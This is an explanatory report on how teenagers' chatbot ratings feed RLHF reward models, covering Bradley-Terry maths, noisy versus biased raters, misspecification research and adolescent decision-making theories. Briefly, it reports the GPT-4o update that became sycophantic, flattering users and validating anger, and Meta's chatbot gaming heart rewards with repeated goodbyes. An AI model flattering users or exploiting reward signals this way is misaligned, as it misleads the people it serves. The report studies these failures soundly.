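# Adolescent feedback as a training signal for AI systems that learn from human preferences

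## How teenagers' ratings and clicks become training data

Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT partly on human reactions. People read a chatbot's answers and mark which ones are better. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those marks, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. This technique is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the people who supply the reactions are adolescents, defined here as people aged 13 to 17 unless a study uses its own age range. Whether a teenager's ratings and habits of use are valid evidence of what that teenager prefers, and how much weight a reward model should give them, depends on statistics and developmental psychology, and also on moral and legal judgments that no experiment can settle.

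Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis the night before a biology quiz. The answer is short, friendly and mostly right. The student presses the thumbs-up button and closes the app.

Many teenagers use chatbots and could therefore give feedback on their answers. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 conducted in autumn 2025, found that 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots and about three in ten of all teenagers used them daily. It also found that 54% had used one for schoolwork and 12% for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey from March 2026, found that 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 or 17 had used a chatbot. The samples and questions differ, so the gap between the surveys is not a reliable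 measure of growth, and neither figure measures how many teenagers ever rate an answer.

### From a thumbs-up to a changed chatbot

The developer's servers first store the button press and the surrounding text. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, may then train on the entire conversation, even if the user has otherwise opted out, according to its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, keeps the conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback. This protects privacy, but it also separates the feedback from the age on the account. Unless the company copies an age label across separately, a developer can't weight a 15-year-old's rating differently. The age on the account may also be wrong. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, yet the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half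 of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) puts use among American 9-year-olds at 36%.

Next, the click has to become a row in a dataset. A standard row holds a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer a person preferred. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from a public dataset. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that this might have changed, and the person chose the second answer.

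The student's thumbs-up does not fit this format, because the student saw only one answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes two ways around this problem: interfaces that show users two answers side by side, and training methods that accept a single label of "good" or "bad". Developers can also train a classifier to predict the button press.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that Meta built from the heart reactions users can attach to messages from its Meta AI chatbot. Each of the million examples contains up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, the chatbot's answer and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for no heart. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, but the team oversampled messages with hearts until they made up a tenth of the data.

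A missing heart counts as a zero in this scheme, so a user who loved an answer but pressed nothing looks the same as one who hated it. People who press hearts freely therefore have disproportionate influence. If teenagers sent a tenth of all messages and pressed hearts at twice the adult rate, they would supply about 18% of the hearts. These figures are hypothetical, and we could not calculate real ones from Meta's training examples because age is not among the fields that Han and colleagues list.

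For data in pairs, the standard way to fit a reward model is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score and assumes that people usually, but not always, pick the answer with the higher score. With a term for the rater's consistency, the formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

Here P is the probability that the rater picks answer A over answer B, and r_A and r_B are the rater's scores, or rewards, for the two answers. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The rationality coefficient β measures how closely the rater's choices follow those scores.

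Suppose the friendly explanation of photosynthesis has a score of 2 for our student, a drier one has a score of 1, and β is 1. The student then picks the friendly one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. The probability is 62% if β is 0.5, 95% if β is 3, and 50% if β is 0. "Rationality" is a slightly misleading name for β, because someone who really does value flattery and picks the more flattering answer every time has a very high β.

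Researchers do not agree on the scale for β. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) allows any value from zero upwards, while *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) runs it from −1, for an adversarial worker who tends to pick the worse answer, to 1, for a worker who follows the basic Bradley-Terry model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods use one fixed β for the overall noisiness of the feedback rather than estimating it for each person. Lambert writes the formula without β, which amounts to setting it to 1 for everybody, whether they are 15 or 50. How much harm that does depends on whether raters' errors are random or lean in one direction.

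The formula also limits what anyone can learn from choices. Adding five points to every score changes no probability, so only differences between scores carry information, as Liu and colleagues point out. Because β multiplies the difference, doubling β has the same effect as doubling the difference. If a student picks the friendly answer 62% of the time, it is impossible to tell from the choices alone whether the student cares only a little about the difference and chooses carefully, or cares a good deal and chooses carelessly.

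Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model is usually itself a language model, altered to output a single number as its score for an answer. For each pair, the training program computes a penalty, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and changes the model to reduce it. If the model already scores the chosen answer one point higher, the penalty is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer one point lower, the penalty is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is almost three times as large. A group whose taste differs from the majority's therefore still influences the result, because its labels cause larger corrections than labels that agree with the majority, until the scores settle at a compromise.

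The developer then has the chatbot write answers to many prompts, scores them with the reward model, and changes the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its earlier version, because the reward model is only an approximation and optimising hard for its scores tends to exploit its flaws. At Meta, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt and training used the best-scoring one. Han and colleagues combined the heart predictor with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and compared different weights for it. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none. At a base rate of one heart per thousand messages, that is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

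One student's press makes no difference that anybody could detect. A tendency that many 15-year-olds share could make one.

### Paid raters, buttons and mere use

Much preference data comes from professional workers rather than ordinary users. Lambert reports that these workers generate the datasets for the most popular language models, following detailed written instructions. Presumably few are minors, since they have to be hired. Teenagers can still contribute to the training data through the prompts they write. Meta drew some of the prompts for its helpfulness training from real use of its products, and in a system like that, a teenager's question can influence the chatbot's behavior even if adults did all the rating.

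Explicit feedback is any deliberate judgment by a user, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, or a choice between two answers. (Han and colleagues call hearts an "implicit" signal, but a user has to hold down a message and select one, so they count as explicit here.) Any teenager with an account can give it, but it is less clear whether they know what they are contributing to. In the Common Sense Media survey, 71% of 9- to 17-year-olds correctly said that chatbots might use what people tell them for training, though most of those picked "probably true" over "definitely true". Even those who know this may not mean a thumbs-up as a vote on how the next chatbot should behave.

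Engagement data is behaviour that a developer treats as a sign of preference, such as time spent, the number of messages or a return visit the next day. Users don't have to rate anything to produce it, so every teenager who uses a chatbot does. Their engagement can also influence which model a developer releases to everyone, even if it is never used as a reward in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests a candidate model on a small share of users and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns before deciding whether to launch it.

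Explicit feedback and engagement are harder to separate in practice than these definitions suggest. Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with people coming back. Among new users, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, and the same rise in thumbs-up with 5% higher odds. These are correlations, and people who were already keen on the chatbot may have done more of both. Still, a developer who chooses ratings for their link to return visits indirectly brings engagement into the reward model.

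Teenagers who keep returning to an AI system do not necessarily like it. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time, but only 11% of those users said they enjoyed it "a lot". The institute suggests that they may treat it as a tool, like a search engine, or feel ambivalent about it. Habit may play a part too. Among 9- to 17-year-olds who used AI daily, 42% told Common Sense Media that they would find it hard to go without it for a month. Their daily visits might reflect enjoyment, homework or difficulty stopping, and a visit counter records all of these in the same way.

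### What a rating would have to show

A measurement is valid to the degree that it captures what it is meant to measure. A thumbs-up can fall short in several ways, and passing one test of validity is little evidence that it would pass the others.

One is stability, or whether the same student would rate the same answer the same way next week. If students often wouldn't, β is low, and the developer needs more ratings to learn the same thing. Almost all the research on how consistently adolescents choose comes from tasks other than judging AI output, so it is only indirect evidence here. Raters can also be inconsistent without being careless. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) discusses people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different feature decides each comparison. Each choice may be sincere, but no set of scores fits all three.

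A stable judgment may still be about the wrong quality. Meta used hearts as a sign of satisfaction, but users often gave them to cheerful messages at the end of a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. After training with the heaviest weight on hearts, the chatbot put "bye" in 2.8% of its answers, up from 0.72%, and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. That result covers Meta's users in general, not teenagers specifically. In the photosynthesis example, the developer wants to know whether the explanation was correct and useful, but a student who is just learning the material may not be able to judge this well. Only 35% of the 9- to 17-year-olds in the Common Sense Media survey knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. Adults were not asked this question and might have done no better.

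Age groups may also understand the thumbs-up button differently. If 15-year-olds press it to mean "thanks, I'm done" and 50-year-olds press it to mean "this is accurate", equal rates of thumbs-up hide different judgments. Before comparing groups on a questionnaire, psychologists test whether it measures the same thing in each group, a property called measurement invariance. Meta's hearts clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, so a heart plausibly means different things to different people, but it is unknown whether those differences follow age.

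People may also come to regret what they rated highly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that included, among other changes, a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbot became sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. In its first statement, reproduced in the developer forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users in the small trial before launch had seemed to like the model. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, though it blamed the combination of changes rather than that signal alone. Our student might reconsider a rating at the quiz the next morning or ten years later, and it is not obvious that the later judgment should always take priority.

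How well teenagers' ratings suit a model also depends on whom the model is meant to serve. In a chatbot built for secondary schools, teenagers are exactly the right population, and using adult raters would need justification. The choice is harder for a chatbot meant for everyone. Suppose adults prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, teenagers prefer B to A 70% of the time, and teenagers supply a fifth of the ratings. In the pooled data A wins 62% of comparisons, and with β set to 1 the reward model scores A about 0.49 points above B. Adults' ratings alone would have put A ahead by 0.85, and teenagers' ratings alone would have put B ahead by the same amount. The chatbot therefore favors the answer teenagers usually reject, even though nobody misjudged anything. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result that pairwise choices alone do not reveal the hidden groups in such a mixture,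 and that raters have to rank three or more answers to reveal them. A reliable age label would show at least the division between teenagers and adults, so it matters that the label may be lost when the developer stores the rating.

These questions all concern whether a rating is good evidence, which is separate from whether it should count. A teenager who chooses erratically may still have a fair claim to some say over a product that teenagers use every day. Another may consistently want a chatbot that does all their homework, and a developer could predict that wish exactly and still have good reason not to grant it. Whether a company may collect a rating at all depends on law and consent rather than the quality of the evidence, so it could have no right to keep even the most informative rating in the dataset.

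## What a reward model learns from noisy and biased raters

Raters sometimes pick the worse of two answers through carelessness, which produces choice noise, or inconsistency that favours no particular option. They may also pick it because they are steadily drawn to jokes, flattery or finished homework, which produces systematic bias, a push in one direction. Noise mostly means that a developer needs more labels. But bias can make the reward model score the worse answer higher, and extra labels then only make the mistake more certain.

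### An invented pool of adults and adolescents

Every number in this example is invented. A prompt has two answers, A and B, and every adult and adolescent values A one point more than B. Adults have a rationality coefficient of β = 2 and adolescents have β = 1. Adults pick A 88% of the time and adolescents 73%, according to the formula for paired choices.

Standard training ignores who supplied each label. The reward model has to match the pooled win probability, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines as the average of the individual raters' chances of preferring one answer to the other. If each group supplies half the labels, that average is about 81%. A reward model fitted with β = 1 for everyone then scores A 1.42 points above B, compared with 2 points if adults had supplied all the labels. A still ranks above B, and would with any other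 mixture of the groups, because every rater in the pool picks A more often than B.

Now suppose that B is a finished essay, while A explains how to write one. The immediate appeal of a finished essay adds 1.5 points to B whenever an adolescent compares the two. For adolescents, A is now half a point behind, and they choose it about 38% of the time. When adolescents supply half the labels, A still wins 63% of comparisons, but its lead drops to 0.53 points. If s is the adolescents' share of the labels, B ranks above A when 0.88(1 − s) + 0.38s is below 0.5, or when s is above about 76%.

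| Adolescents' share of labels | How often A wins if adolescents are only noisy | How often A wins if they are also drawn to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 88% |
| 20% | 85% | 78% |
| 50% | 81% | 63% |
| 80% | 76% | 48% |
| 100% | 73% | 38% |

A developer would need roughly five times as many labels from the noisy adolescents as from the adults to establish with the same confidence that A is the favourite. This is expensive, but it works. Collecting more labels from the biased adolescents instead makes the developer more likely to conclude that B is the favourite. The majority favours B about 80% of the time in a sample of 11 of their labels, and more than 99% of the time in a sample of 101.

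Whether a bias changes the ranking depends on its size. If the finished essay added 0.9 points instead of 1.5, adolescents would still pick A slightly more than half the time, and A would rank first no matter what share of the labels came from them. A bias can therefore reverse the ranking of two responses that are close in quality, but not of two that are far apart.

Consistency also makes a biased group more influential. Biased adolescents with β = 2 would pick A only 27% of the time, and they could flip the ranking by supplying about 62% of the labels. Carelessness reduces the effect of their bias on the reward model, so trying to improve teenagers' ratings just by getting them to concentrate could increase that effect.

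### When noise does damage

The pooled figure of 81% describes neither group. Similarly, *PEBS* (2026) argues that when raters use a 0-to-100 scale differently, pooled training ignores who gave each rating and fits an average rater who matches no individual. Still, a reward model can often learn the correct ranking from a pool like this.

On this one pair, labels from the equal pool of unbiased raters are indistinguishable from labels from an all-adult pool with about 10% swapped at random. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar experiment on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons. Randomly swapping 10% of the labels reduced the reward models' accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But swapping 16% halved the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers for one model, and swapping 33% halved it for a larger one. With 50% swapped, the labels contained no information,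 yet the scores had a correlation of 0.39 with answer length, up from 0.16 with the original labels. So noise can itself introduce bias, because a reward model relies more on superficial features when the labels contain little information.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found that performance fell gradually. Its reward model scored 0.804 on the RewardBench benchmark after training with 25% random labels, and 0.757 with 50%. A systematic shift in the rating scale made no meaningful difference. This fits the formula, because adding 1.5 points to both A and B cancels out. A systematic error therefore does harm only if it favours some answers over others.

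The adolescents in the invented example are twice as noisy as the adults. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested doubled noise in a small simulated world, where raters who would label a pair correctly 90% of the time do so only 75% of the time once the noise doubles. The learning method coped with 10% more noise but did worse when the noise doubled.

Noise also varies between datasets and prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, compared with 4% in HelpSteer, another human-labelled dataset. It also notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. These estimates are hard to interpret because a careless rater and a rater with unusual taste both disagree with the majority.

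Uneven noise can even reverse a ranking. Suppose everybody values an invented answer, C, half a point more than A. Adults compare only A with B, and unbiased adolescents compare only C with B. The adults' choices imply that A leads B by 2 points, and the adolescents' choices imply that C leads B by 1.5. The reward model therefore ranks A above C, although everybody values C more. Something similar could happen if a developer tested one version of a chatbot mainly in schools and another mainly in offices.

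*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which covers distortions caused by a rater's condition, argues that reward models are likely to learn a bias that has a consistent direction, is concentrated on certain prompts and affects many raters at once. Feedback from teenagers who all use a chatbot the night before an exam could plausibly have this kind of bias.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses one such bias mathematically, using prompts in which the user has said something false and pairs of answers, one agreeing with the user and one correcting them. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences accurately, whether it favours agreement is determined by a single measure of how those preferences tilt across the pairs. A strongly biased minority of raters can produce the same tilt as a mildly biased majority.

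### Getting the rater wrong

Two earlier studies looked at what happens when a program learns from a person but relies on wrong assumptions about how that person makes decisions. They are the clearest demonstrations of the problem, though neither involved language models or adolescents.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how assuming the wrong β affects reward learning. They simulated people moving around small grids of coloured squares, where each colour had a hidden reward. A program had to infer the rewards from five pieces of feedback, such as a choice between two routes. One version always assumed β = 1, another first estimated β from the simulated person's choices under four known sets of rewards, and a third was given the true β. When the feedback was very noisy, the version with the fixed β did much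 worse than the version that estimated it, which did about as well as the version given the true value. Overestimating β also did more harm than underestimating it.

The asymmetry arises because a higher assumed β gives each mistake more weight. Suppose a program is estimating whether A is one point better than B or one point worse, and the rater picks B. That choice shifts the odds towards B by a factor of 2.7 if the program assumes β = 1, but by a factor of 148 if it assumes β = 5, so one careless click can outweigh a lot of other evidence. Ghosal and colleagues proved that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. With a perfect rater, by contrast, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones under any assumed β. A low guess therefore limits the damage from mistakes and does fairly little harm if the rater makes none.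 A developer who estimated β from adults and applied it to noisier adolescents would be guessing high.

They also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β reduced errors for short-sighted people and for people who cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't reduce errors for people who were too optimistic, and it often did much worse than a program that was given the actual bias.

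In a small study with seven people aged 21 to 58, fitting β helped when participants had to steer with slippery controls. It made little difference when they compared two routes, because they did that almost perfectly. Rating a chatbot is closer to comparing routes, though judging an explanation of photosynthesis is surely harder than judging a path across a grid. The method also requires people to adopt a goal the researchers give them, so that the researchers can see their errors.

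In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) examined what happens when a program mistakes short-sighted people for noisy ones. They simulated people who valued an action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of whatever came next, then altered one part of this calculation at a time, for instance by making the person plan only a few steps ahead. The program inferred the rewards either with the correct account of the bias or by assuming that the person was noisily rational with β = 10. The researchers ran this in 20 random environments, each with 64 possible sets of rewards, and also in a grid and a driving simulation.

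Treating biased people as merely noisy sometimes gave worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the program's initial guess. One of the grids, which has a reward nearby and another further away, shows why. A person who plans at most four steps ahead heads for the near reward without considering the far one. A program that assumes full foresight infers that the near reward is worth almost as much as the far one, or more. Similarly, a student who asks for a finished essay because they haven't thought about next month's exam could look like one who doesn't care about it.

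In many cases, the program did better when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong degree than when it assumed noisy rationality. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness helped.

More surprisingly, bias sometimes made people's values easier to infer. A simulated driver who planned seven steps ahead drove in much the same way whatever they valued, so the program learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they valued speed, and a program that knew about the short horizon learned about half of what there was to learn. This is encouraging in principle, but Chan and colleagues simulated all of their people, and the benefit depends on an accurate model of the bias, which is not readily available for 15-year-olds rating chatbots.

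The two studies seem to disagree about whether a noisy-rational model is useful for short-sighted people, but they made different comparisons. Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10, whereas Ghosal and colleagues compared a fitted β with β = 1. A lower β limits the damage by making the program less confident in its misreading, but it provides no information about the direction of the person's bias.

Later theory has made the contrast between noise and bias more precise. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses programs that infer rewards from an entire course of behaviour. If people are noisily rational, a program that assumes the wrong β still ranks the possible courses of action correctly. But an error in the discount rate, which sets how much less people value later rewards, can lead to an inferred reward nearly unrelated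 to the real one, however small the error. The analysis assumes that the program has an exact description of the behaviour, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a wrong β hurts a program with five pieces of feedback. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the tolerance of a wrong β to cases where β depends on the person's rewards as a whole, but the uneven noise in the example with answer C would still cause errors.

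Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reported a more hopeful result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too found that tiny errors in the model of a person could ruin the inference, but they had to construct rather contrived behaviour to show this. Under certain conditions, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, and for short-sighted people this bound shrinks as the error in the discount rate shrinks. They also collected data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash, and the more accurately the program modelled their behaviour, the better it inferred where they were trying to land.

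Skalse and Abate object that strong log-concavity, one of the conditions, is opaque and that Hong and colleagues left it mostly unexamined. The results are compatible because one concerns the worst case and the other concerns an average under favourable conditions. Knowing roughly how short-sighted adolescents are would therefore probably help, but there is no general guarantee that a small error about them will have small consequences.

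### Noisy, or less interested?

All of this assumes that β is known, but choices alone cannot distinguish a careless rater from one with weaker preferences. Statisticians call carelessness and preference strength unidentifiable here, because more choices cannot separate them. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games, where assuming the wrong amount of noise distorts the scale of the inferred rewards.

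This matters most when age groups disagree. Suppose adults with β = 2 pick A 88% of the time, while adolescents pick B 73% of the time. If the adolescents have β = 1, they prefer B by one point, as much as adults prefer A. If they have β = 2, they prefer B by only half a point. A developer trying to satisfy both groups equally would call the first case a tie and choose A in the second, even though the labels are the same in both. Giving adolescents' labels more or less weight because of carelessness assumes an answer about which β they have.

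Asking the same question twice also does little to distinguish weak preferences from inattention. If the answers are independent, raters who pick A 73% of the time will agree with themselves 61% of the time, compared with 79% for the adults. A low retest score shows that choices are unstable, but people who barely care which answer they get will change their minds just as often as people who care and aren't paying attention.

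Extra kinds of judgment can help separate rewards from noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that two anchors are enough to do this in a model that estimates both. An anchor is a fixed threshold, together with information about whether a single answer exceeds it. For example, a developer might ask students whether an explanation is good enough to revise from, and whether it is good enough to recommend to a friend. This would allow a comparison between ages only if 15-year-olds and 50-year-olds meant the same thing by "good enough".

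Another approach is to estimate consistency from facts about the rater. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) models rationality as a function of the rater's characteristics, which could include age, and notes that estimating it together with the reward is difficult. If adults and adolescents share the same rewards, differences in their choices reveal their relative consistency, but this inference depends heavily on that assumption. In the invented example, where biased adolescents pick A only 38% of the time, a model with shared rewards could fit their choices by giving them a negative β, as if they were trying to pick the worse answer.

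### Preferences and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that when people may be irrational in unknown ways, the order of their preferences is in doubt, not just the scale. They divided a person into a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes every mistake and bias. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward, some planner would produce exactly those actions.

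A student who always picks finished essays over explanations may want finished essays and be good at getting them, or may want to learn but have a bias towards quick results. The same choices would also fit a student who hates finished essays and picks what they want least, or one who wants nothing and picks essays by reflex. All of these accounts predict the same choices, so watching the student for another year wouldn't show which one is right.

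Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest account does not help, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The reflex account is barely longer than a description of the behaviour itself. They argued that a sensible account is probably longer, because it has to specify which tendencies are biases and how strong each one is. The perverse account is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only reverses the sign of both the reward and the planner. They concluded that observers need "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, that nobody can derive from observation alone.

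The claim about the length of the sensible account is the weakest part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. Human behaviour is complicated, so a complicated account of it might still be the shortest available. The same reasoning may also count against simplicity in physics, where a law could "explain" the universe by listing everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless there. But physicists mostly want predictions, and the competing accounts of the student all make the same predictions. A developer wants to know which answer the student would be glad to get, and the accounts differ completely on that. The sign-reversal argument doesn't depend on the conjecture, although the modest assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want would answer it.

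Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, later tried to clarify what the result implies. He considered it relevant, but not a reason for radical scepticism. In his optimistic scenario, people label a few examples of biases and preferences, and an algorithm uses them to interpret psychology papers, fiction and everything else humans have written about motives. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are so entangled that the algorithm goes wrong as soon as it goes beyond the labelled examples. A more intelligent algorithm wouldn't fix this, because the categories themselves are unclear.

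Sammy Martin, in a comment on Armstrong's post, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, because the two often have different biases. For example, people tend to discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences. A student might request finished essays all week and then, on Sunday, say that explanations are better. The discrepancy is evidence that something other than a stable preference is influencing the student's feedback. But treating Sunday's opinion as the truer one is still a normative assumption, and the student may only be saying what a teacher would like to hear.

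Shah and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in 2019 when they tried to learn biases directly from behaviour across similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that this was hard to do without prior knowledge.

### What a developer would need to know about adolescents

The most basic quantity to estimate is how noisy adolescents' choices are when they care about the outcome. A developer could give raters a clear goal, such as finding the biology explanation with fewer factual errors, and count their mistakes, although some would reflect ignorance of biology. A single β for all 13- to 17-year-olds might describe them poorly. In a dataset of judgments about harm, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varied continuously between raters, with no clear split between good and bad ones.

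Bias is harder to measure because it needs a standard of comparison, and adults' ratings are often the wrong one. Comparing the two age groups would miss the bias if adults found the finished essay just as tempting, and would show a bias that didn't exist if adolescents had good reasons to want something different. Comparing adolescents' ratings with their own later judgments avoids this problem but assumes that the later judgments are better.

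The direction of a bias matters because opposite biases partly cancel. In the invented example, suppose half the adolescents feel the 1.5-point pull towards B and the other half feel an equal pull towards A. Together they pick A about 65% of the time, so A still ranks higher and their biases look like noise. A pull that most of them share is far more dangerous, even if each feels it less strongly. The effect of a bias also depends on its size relative to the difference in quality between the answers. A half-point bias is harmless when the better answer leads by three points.

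Each of these numbers probably varies by task. Liu and colleagues point out that a rater may be much more reliable on some kinds of prompt than on others, which a single β per person can't capture. A 16-year-old might be a careful judge of whether a joke is funny, a poor judge of a chemistry explanation, and strongly biased only when an answer offers to do their homework.

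## Dual-systems and imbalance models and their critics

The best-known theories about what adolescents tend to choose are two accounts of risk taking that psychologists proposed in 2008. Both hold that rewards become more attractive in adolescence before self-control has fully matured. If this also applies when teenagers rate AI answers, they should tend to favour the answer with the more immediate reward. But the psychologists were trying to explain injuries, drug use and unintended pregnancies, and their evidence comes from gambling games, questionnaires and brain scans, none of which involved AI output.

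An older explanation of teenage risk-taking was that teenagers reason badly or don't understand the risks. *The Dual Systems Model* (Shulman, Smith and colleagues, 2016) rejects this explanation because by about age 15 adolescents do as well as adults on tests of logical reasoning and risk perception. If 15-year-olds know that something is dangerous and do it anyway, the reason is presumably what they want or how well they control themselves.

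### What matures when

Laurence Steinberg's dual-systems model assigns these two possibilities to two brain systems. The socioemotional system drives people to pursue rewards, and includes the striatum, deep in the brain. The cognitive control system restrains impulses, and relies partly on the outer regions of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. In this model, the hormones of puberty make the socioemotional system more responsive, and its responsiveness then declines in early adulthood. Meanwhile, cognitive control improves steadily into the early twenties. People should therefore be most inclined to take risks in middle adolescence, which Shulman and colleagues define as ages 14 to 17.

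BJ Casey's imbalance model describes the same slow growth in control but a different curve for reward. In *The adolescent brain*, Casey, Getz and Galvan (2008) proposed that adolescents respond strongly to incentives while their impulse control is still immature, which would explain why behaviour does not simply improve with age. As Shulman and colleagues describe the model, responsiveness to reward rises until mid-adolescence and then levels off. On this account, adults are more cautious because their stronger control makes the reward system harder to arouse, whereas in Steinberg's model responsiveness to reward declines on its own.

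An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect ratings. In the earlier choice between a finished essay and an explanation that the student values one point more, suppose the essay's immediate pull is worth 2 points to a 15-year-old and self-control cancels half a point of it. That leaves the same 1.5-point bias as before. By age 25, self-control cancels the whole pull in both models, but the pull itself has shrunk only in Steinberg's. With β set to 1 throughout, the models predict the same for adults until something, such as a deadline, halves the adults' self-control.

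| Rater | Pull of the essay | Self-control | Picks the explanation | Picks it with self-control halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 15, either model | 2 | 0.5 | 38% | 32% |
| Age 25, dual-systems model | 1 | 1 | 73% | 62% |
| Age 25, imbalance model | 2 | 2 | 73% | 50% |

On this simple reading, a developer who believed the imbalance model would have to worry about hurried adults as well as teenagers.

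The limited evidence on this point favours Steinberg. Shulman's group analysed questionnaires that people answered every two years between the ages of 10 and 25, and found that growth in impulse control did not predict a later fall in sensation seeking, the taste for new and intense experiences. Casey's model has also changed since 2008. *Expectations of Social Consequences Impact Anticipated Involvement in Health-Risk Behavior During Adolescence* notes that the model has explicitly moved away from a division into two systems.

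In Luna and Wright's version of the dual-systems model, control reaches its adult level by mid-adolescence, so only the response to reward sets teenagers apart. Monique Ernst's triadic model adds a third system, for emotion and avoidance, though Shulman and colleagues find little evidence that it helps to explain adolescent risk taking.

### The case for a stronger pull

Shulman and colleagues argue that research since 2008 has strengthened the dual-systems model. Some of their better evidence comes from a card game with two decks that win money over time and two that lose it. On each turn the computer chose a deck and the player decided whether to play or pass, so the researchers could separate attraction to winning decks from avoidance of losing ones. Players aged 14 to 21 learned to play the winning decks faster than players aged 10 to 13 or 22 to 25. A later study of more than 5,000 people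 found the same pattern. This is odd evidence for recklessness, though, because playing the winning decks is the right choice.

In another experiment, people had to press a button when they saw some faces and hold back when they saw others. Only 13- to 17-year-olds found it harder to hold back from a happy face than from a calm one. A second team ran a similar experiment and did not find this.

Brain scans fairly consistently show a stronger response in the striatum in adolescents than in adults when they receive a reward. For anticipated rewards, some studies find a stronger response in adolescents, some a weaker one and some no difference. A student rates an answer after reading it, so the response to receiving a reward is probably more relevant. But a stronger response in the striatum does not show that the student has overrated the answer.

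The model also predicts that adolescents will decide more like adults in calm conditions, which could be more useful to a developer than its prediction about age. One team ran two versions of a card game. Adolescents took more risks than adults and made worse use of information about the odds, but only in the emotionally arousing version. The presence of friends can have a similar effect. Shulman and colleagues conclude that when adolescents are not aroused and have time to deliberate, their judgments are quite similar to adults'.

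If the dual-systems model is right, a student who compares two explanations of photosynthesis at a desk, with no deadline, should therefore rate them much as an adult would. The same student's ratings should be biased when the student is excited, upset or able to finish homework with one click. In the invented example, if a calm setting cuts the pull of the essay from 2 points to 0.5, self-control cancels the remaining pull, and the 15-year-old picks the explanation 73% of the time instead of 38%.

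### Brain scans and behaviour outside the laboratory

Pfeifer and Allen published an influential critique in 2012. Strang, Chein and Steinberg (2013), in *The value of the dual systems model of adolescent risk-taking*, set out its three main objections and replied to each.

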